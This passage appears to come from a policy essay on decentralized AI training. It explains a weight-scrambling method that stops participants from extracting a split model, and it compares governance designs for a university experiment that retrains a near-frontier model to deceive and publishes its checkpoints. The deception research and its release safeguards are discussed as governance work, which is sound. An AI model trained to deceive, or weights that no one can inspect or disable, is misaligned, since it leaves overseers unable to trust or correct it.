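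A network can divide a model into consecutive stages, each on a different participant's machine, which passes its result to the next. But a thief could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) counter this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* by regularly scrambling neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out.

Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 2, for a total of 12. The network multiplies the first number by 3 and divides the second by 3, which gives 18 and ⅔. Later it does the same with 2, which gives 36 and ⅓. The total is still 12 each time. But a thief who copied the 18 and later copied the ⅓ gets 6, and the stolen model doesn't work. The real method replaces 2 and 3 with large random tables of numbers, which the participants delete after use:

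*V* → *VT* and *U* → *T*⁻¹*U*, so that (*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*

*V* is the last table of weights in one stage, *U* is the first in the next, and *T* is the random table.

Long and colleagues applied this scrambling 10,000 times to two small models, with half a billion and one billion weights, and the models' performance hardly changed. Scrambling every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3%. A thief who assembled mismatched stages and retrained them needed at least 60% of the computation required to train the model from scratch. All these tests simulated the network on a single machine.

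The method does not stop a thief who holds every stage at once. Pluralis divided its 8-billion-weight model into seven stages, according to *Agora* (2026). If a network randomly assigned 17 of a thief's devices to seven stages, they would cover all seven 56% of the time. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small part of the network. More stages, fewer copies of each stage and better identity checks would all help, but identity checks would need another gatekeeper.

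Public experiments have shown that people can train a divided model over the internet. Pluralis says that more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips took part in a run it held in 2025. Its *What is Agora?* reports that the 8-billion-weight model finished training in May 2026 on 532 billion tokens, and that a 13-billion-weight test followed in September. By the usual formula, the May run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a hundredth of the total for Marin's latest model. However, a Pluralis dashboard showed that the company supplied 92% of the computing power itself, so it almost certainly had machines at every stage and could have assembled the whole model.

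Other groups have worked on a larger scale. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run that split a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages and reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre. Lidin's *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a run open to anyone, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used about a fifth of Marin's computation, but Covenant's method gives participants copies of the whole model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models. It expected the gap to shrink but not to disappear this decade.

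If Pluralis's method succeeded, it would create a problem for safety research. The method would prevent any one party in a commons from releasing the model, but Long and colleagues concede that nobody could inspect the model's weights or disable them.

### The deception experiment under each design

The university group wants to retrain a near-frontier model to deceive, then publish the checkpoints. The table shows what would probably happen under each design. The estimated times assume a three-month review (as in the NAIRR pilot), monthly deadlines for companies and appeals, and scheduled releases every six months.

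| Design | Who says yes | How long it takes | What the group publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate allocation | Outside reviewers | Up to three months | Everything, including the checkpoints |
| Rules for refusal, with a closed model | The company or its university partner; an outside body on appeal | One month, or two with an appeal | Findings, after up to 90 days; the company keeps the weights |
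| Scheduled opening | Evaluators approve the original model; a chip supplier approves the experiment | Three months on average until the next release, plus the wait for chips | Everything the licence allows |
| Split secret | Two of three holders | About a month for each decision | Code, measurements and detection methods; checkpoints only after another vote |
| Project Tapestry | The group's own institution, if it is a partner | Little delay once a suitable model exists | Whatever the institution and licence allow |
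| Model that nobody holds in full | Enough participants to retrain every stage | Impossible to predict | Test results, but no checkpoints |

Separate allocation would let the experiment start but leave the release entirely to the group. The rules for refusal would protect tests of deception in a released closed model, but would not require the company to retrain that model to deceive. Tapestry has no model near the frontier yet. A model that nobody holds in full would not work for this experiment, because the group needs to compare complete checkpoints.

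The best arrangement combines separate allocation of chip time with a split secret. The group should start from Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. Outside reviewers would grant the chip time within three months. Three release holders, for example a board elected by users, a government testing institute and a university abroad, would agree on what the group may publish. The commons' machines would encrypt every checkpoint on creation. The group would publish its code, measurements and detection methods as soon as it finished the work, and rival teams, including those that doubted the result, could test their own methods on the checkpoints inside the commons.

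After a year the holders would vote on publishing the checkpoints. By then stronger open-weight models would probably be available, so the release would add less to what attackers could already do. Two of the three holders could reasonably approve it. If a company had instead let the group start from a closed frontier model, the holders should refuse to publish for as long as that model was ahead of the open ones.

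Nobody can force the group to accept this arrangement. Because Kimi K3 is public, the group could rent chips from a cloud company, run the experiment there and post the checkpoints the same day. The commons can attach conditions only if it offers something the group can't easily buy, such as free computing time on a large cluster or engineers who know how to retrain a model of that size.
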